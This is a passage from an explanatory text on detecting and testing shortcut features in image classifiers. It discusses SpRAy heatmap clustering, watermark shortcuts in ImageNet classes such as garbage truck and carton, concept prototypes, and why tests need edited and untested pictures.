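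SpRAy can miss shortcuts, and some of the groups it finds aren't shortcuts. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, measured this with handwritten digits. They trained ten networks, and for each one they coloured a fifth of the pictures of a single digit. They then coloured all the test pictures to see whether the network would mistake them for that digit. SpRAy exposed most of the colour shortcuts but missed the one for the digit 8, although that network often mistook coloured digits for eights. For the digit 1, the groups were clearly separate, but the colour caused comparatively little confusion.

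Anders and colleagues also applied SpRAy to ImageNet and scored each class by how cleanly its heatmaps fell into separate groups. High scores were a good guide to likely shortcuts, but some classes with very low scores had them too. For "swimming trunks", the two most distinct groups contained good pictures of trunks, and the shortcut appeared in the third, which showed men's bare upper bodies.

They then tested several candidates by adding them to every validation picture from a set of 100 classes:

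- **Jigsaw puzzle.** A pattern of puzzle pieces made accuracy collapse.
- **Carton.** Chinese characters across the middle had a clear effect, but a small "Alibaba" watermark in the corner had only a weak one.
- **Garbage truck.** A watermark in the corner made little difference.

The garbage truck is the most instructive of these. The watermark had only a weak effect, which Anders and colleagues found somewhat surprising, even though the garbage truck pictures formed a well-separated group and the heatmaps showed high relevance on the watermark. Those two findings alone would have suggested that the network detects garbage trucks by the watermark.

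This result doesn't prove that the network ignores the watermark, because the measure was accuracy, which changes only if the watermark outweighs everything else in the picture. The watermark might still help the network recognise real garbage trucks, where it only has to add to other evidence. To test that, researchers would need to remove it from pictures of garbage trucks and record the class score. Adding an artefact to other pictures shows whether it can override the object, while removing it from pictures of its own class shows how much the class score depends on it. Lapuschkin and colleagues ran both tests for the horse tag.

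Concept prototypes can similarly suggest candidates. In Dreyer and colleagues' PCX prototype for "carton", the most characteristic concept was a grey Chinese watermark. They also found a group of unusual carton pictures with cats sitting in the boxes, where the network used cat features as evidence for "carton". When they used more prototypes, these pictures got a separate one. Li and colleagues' experiment supports the watermark as a real shortcut, though in other networks. The cat features need a similar test, such as removing the cat from the box, or putting the same cat on a sofa and checking whether the "carton" score rises.

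### Pictures that nobody tested

Researchers often test a statement on the pictures that are most likely to support it. This is a sensible way to find out whether an effect exists, but it can't show how common the effect is. *SwordBench* (2026), a set of tests for methods that steer image networks, adds text watermarks such as "church" to pictures of other things and keeps only the combinations of class and text that cause a large drop in accuracy. These combinations are useful for testing a remedy, but an average over them would greatly exaggerate how much watermarks reduce accuracy for a typical class.

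A random sample of the class avoids this problem, but only for pictures like those already in the collection. If nearly every surfboard comes with a person, even a very large sample will contain few surfboards on their own, and those are the pictures for which the statement matters most. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) explains why more data of the same kind doesn't help. Two accounts of how the pictures came about can fit the training data equally well but differ on which features will remain reliable elsewhere. Edited pictures supply the missing information. For example, removing a watermark while keeping the label "carton" shows that the watermark isn't part of what makes something a carton.

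But each edit tests only a shortcut that someone has thought of. Pictures of cartons often have a web address or a date in the bottom right corner as well as the characters in the middle. If only the characters are erased, the score may drop only slightly because the network is using the corner text instead. Li and colleagues found that training a network to ignore one shortcut can make it rely more on another, so a statement that passed every test on the original network needs to be tested again after any retraining.
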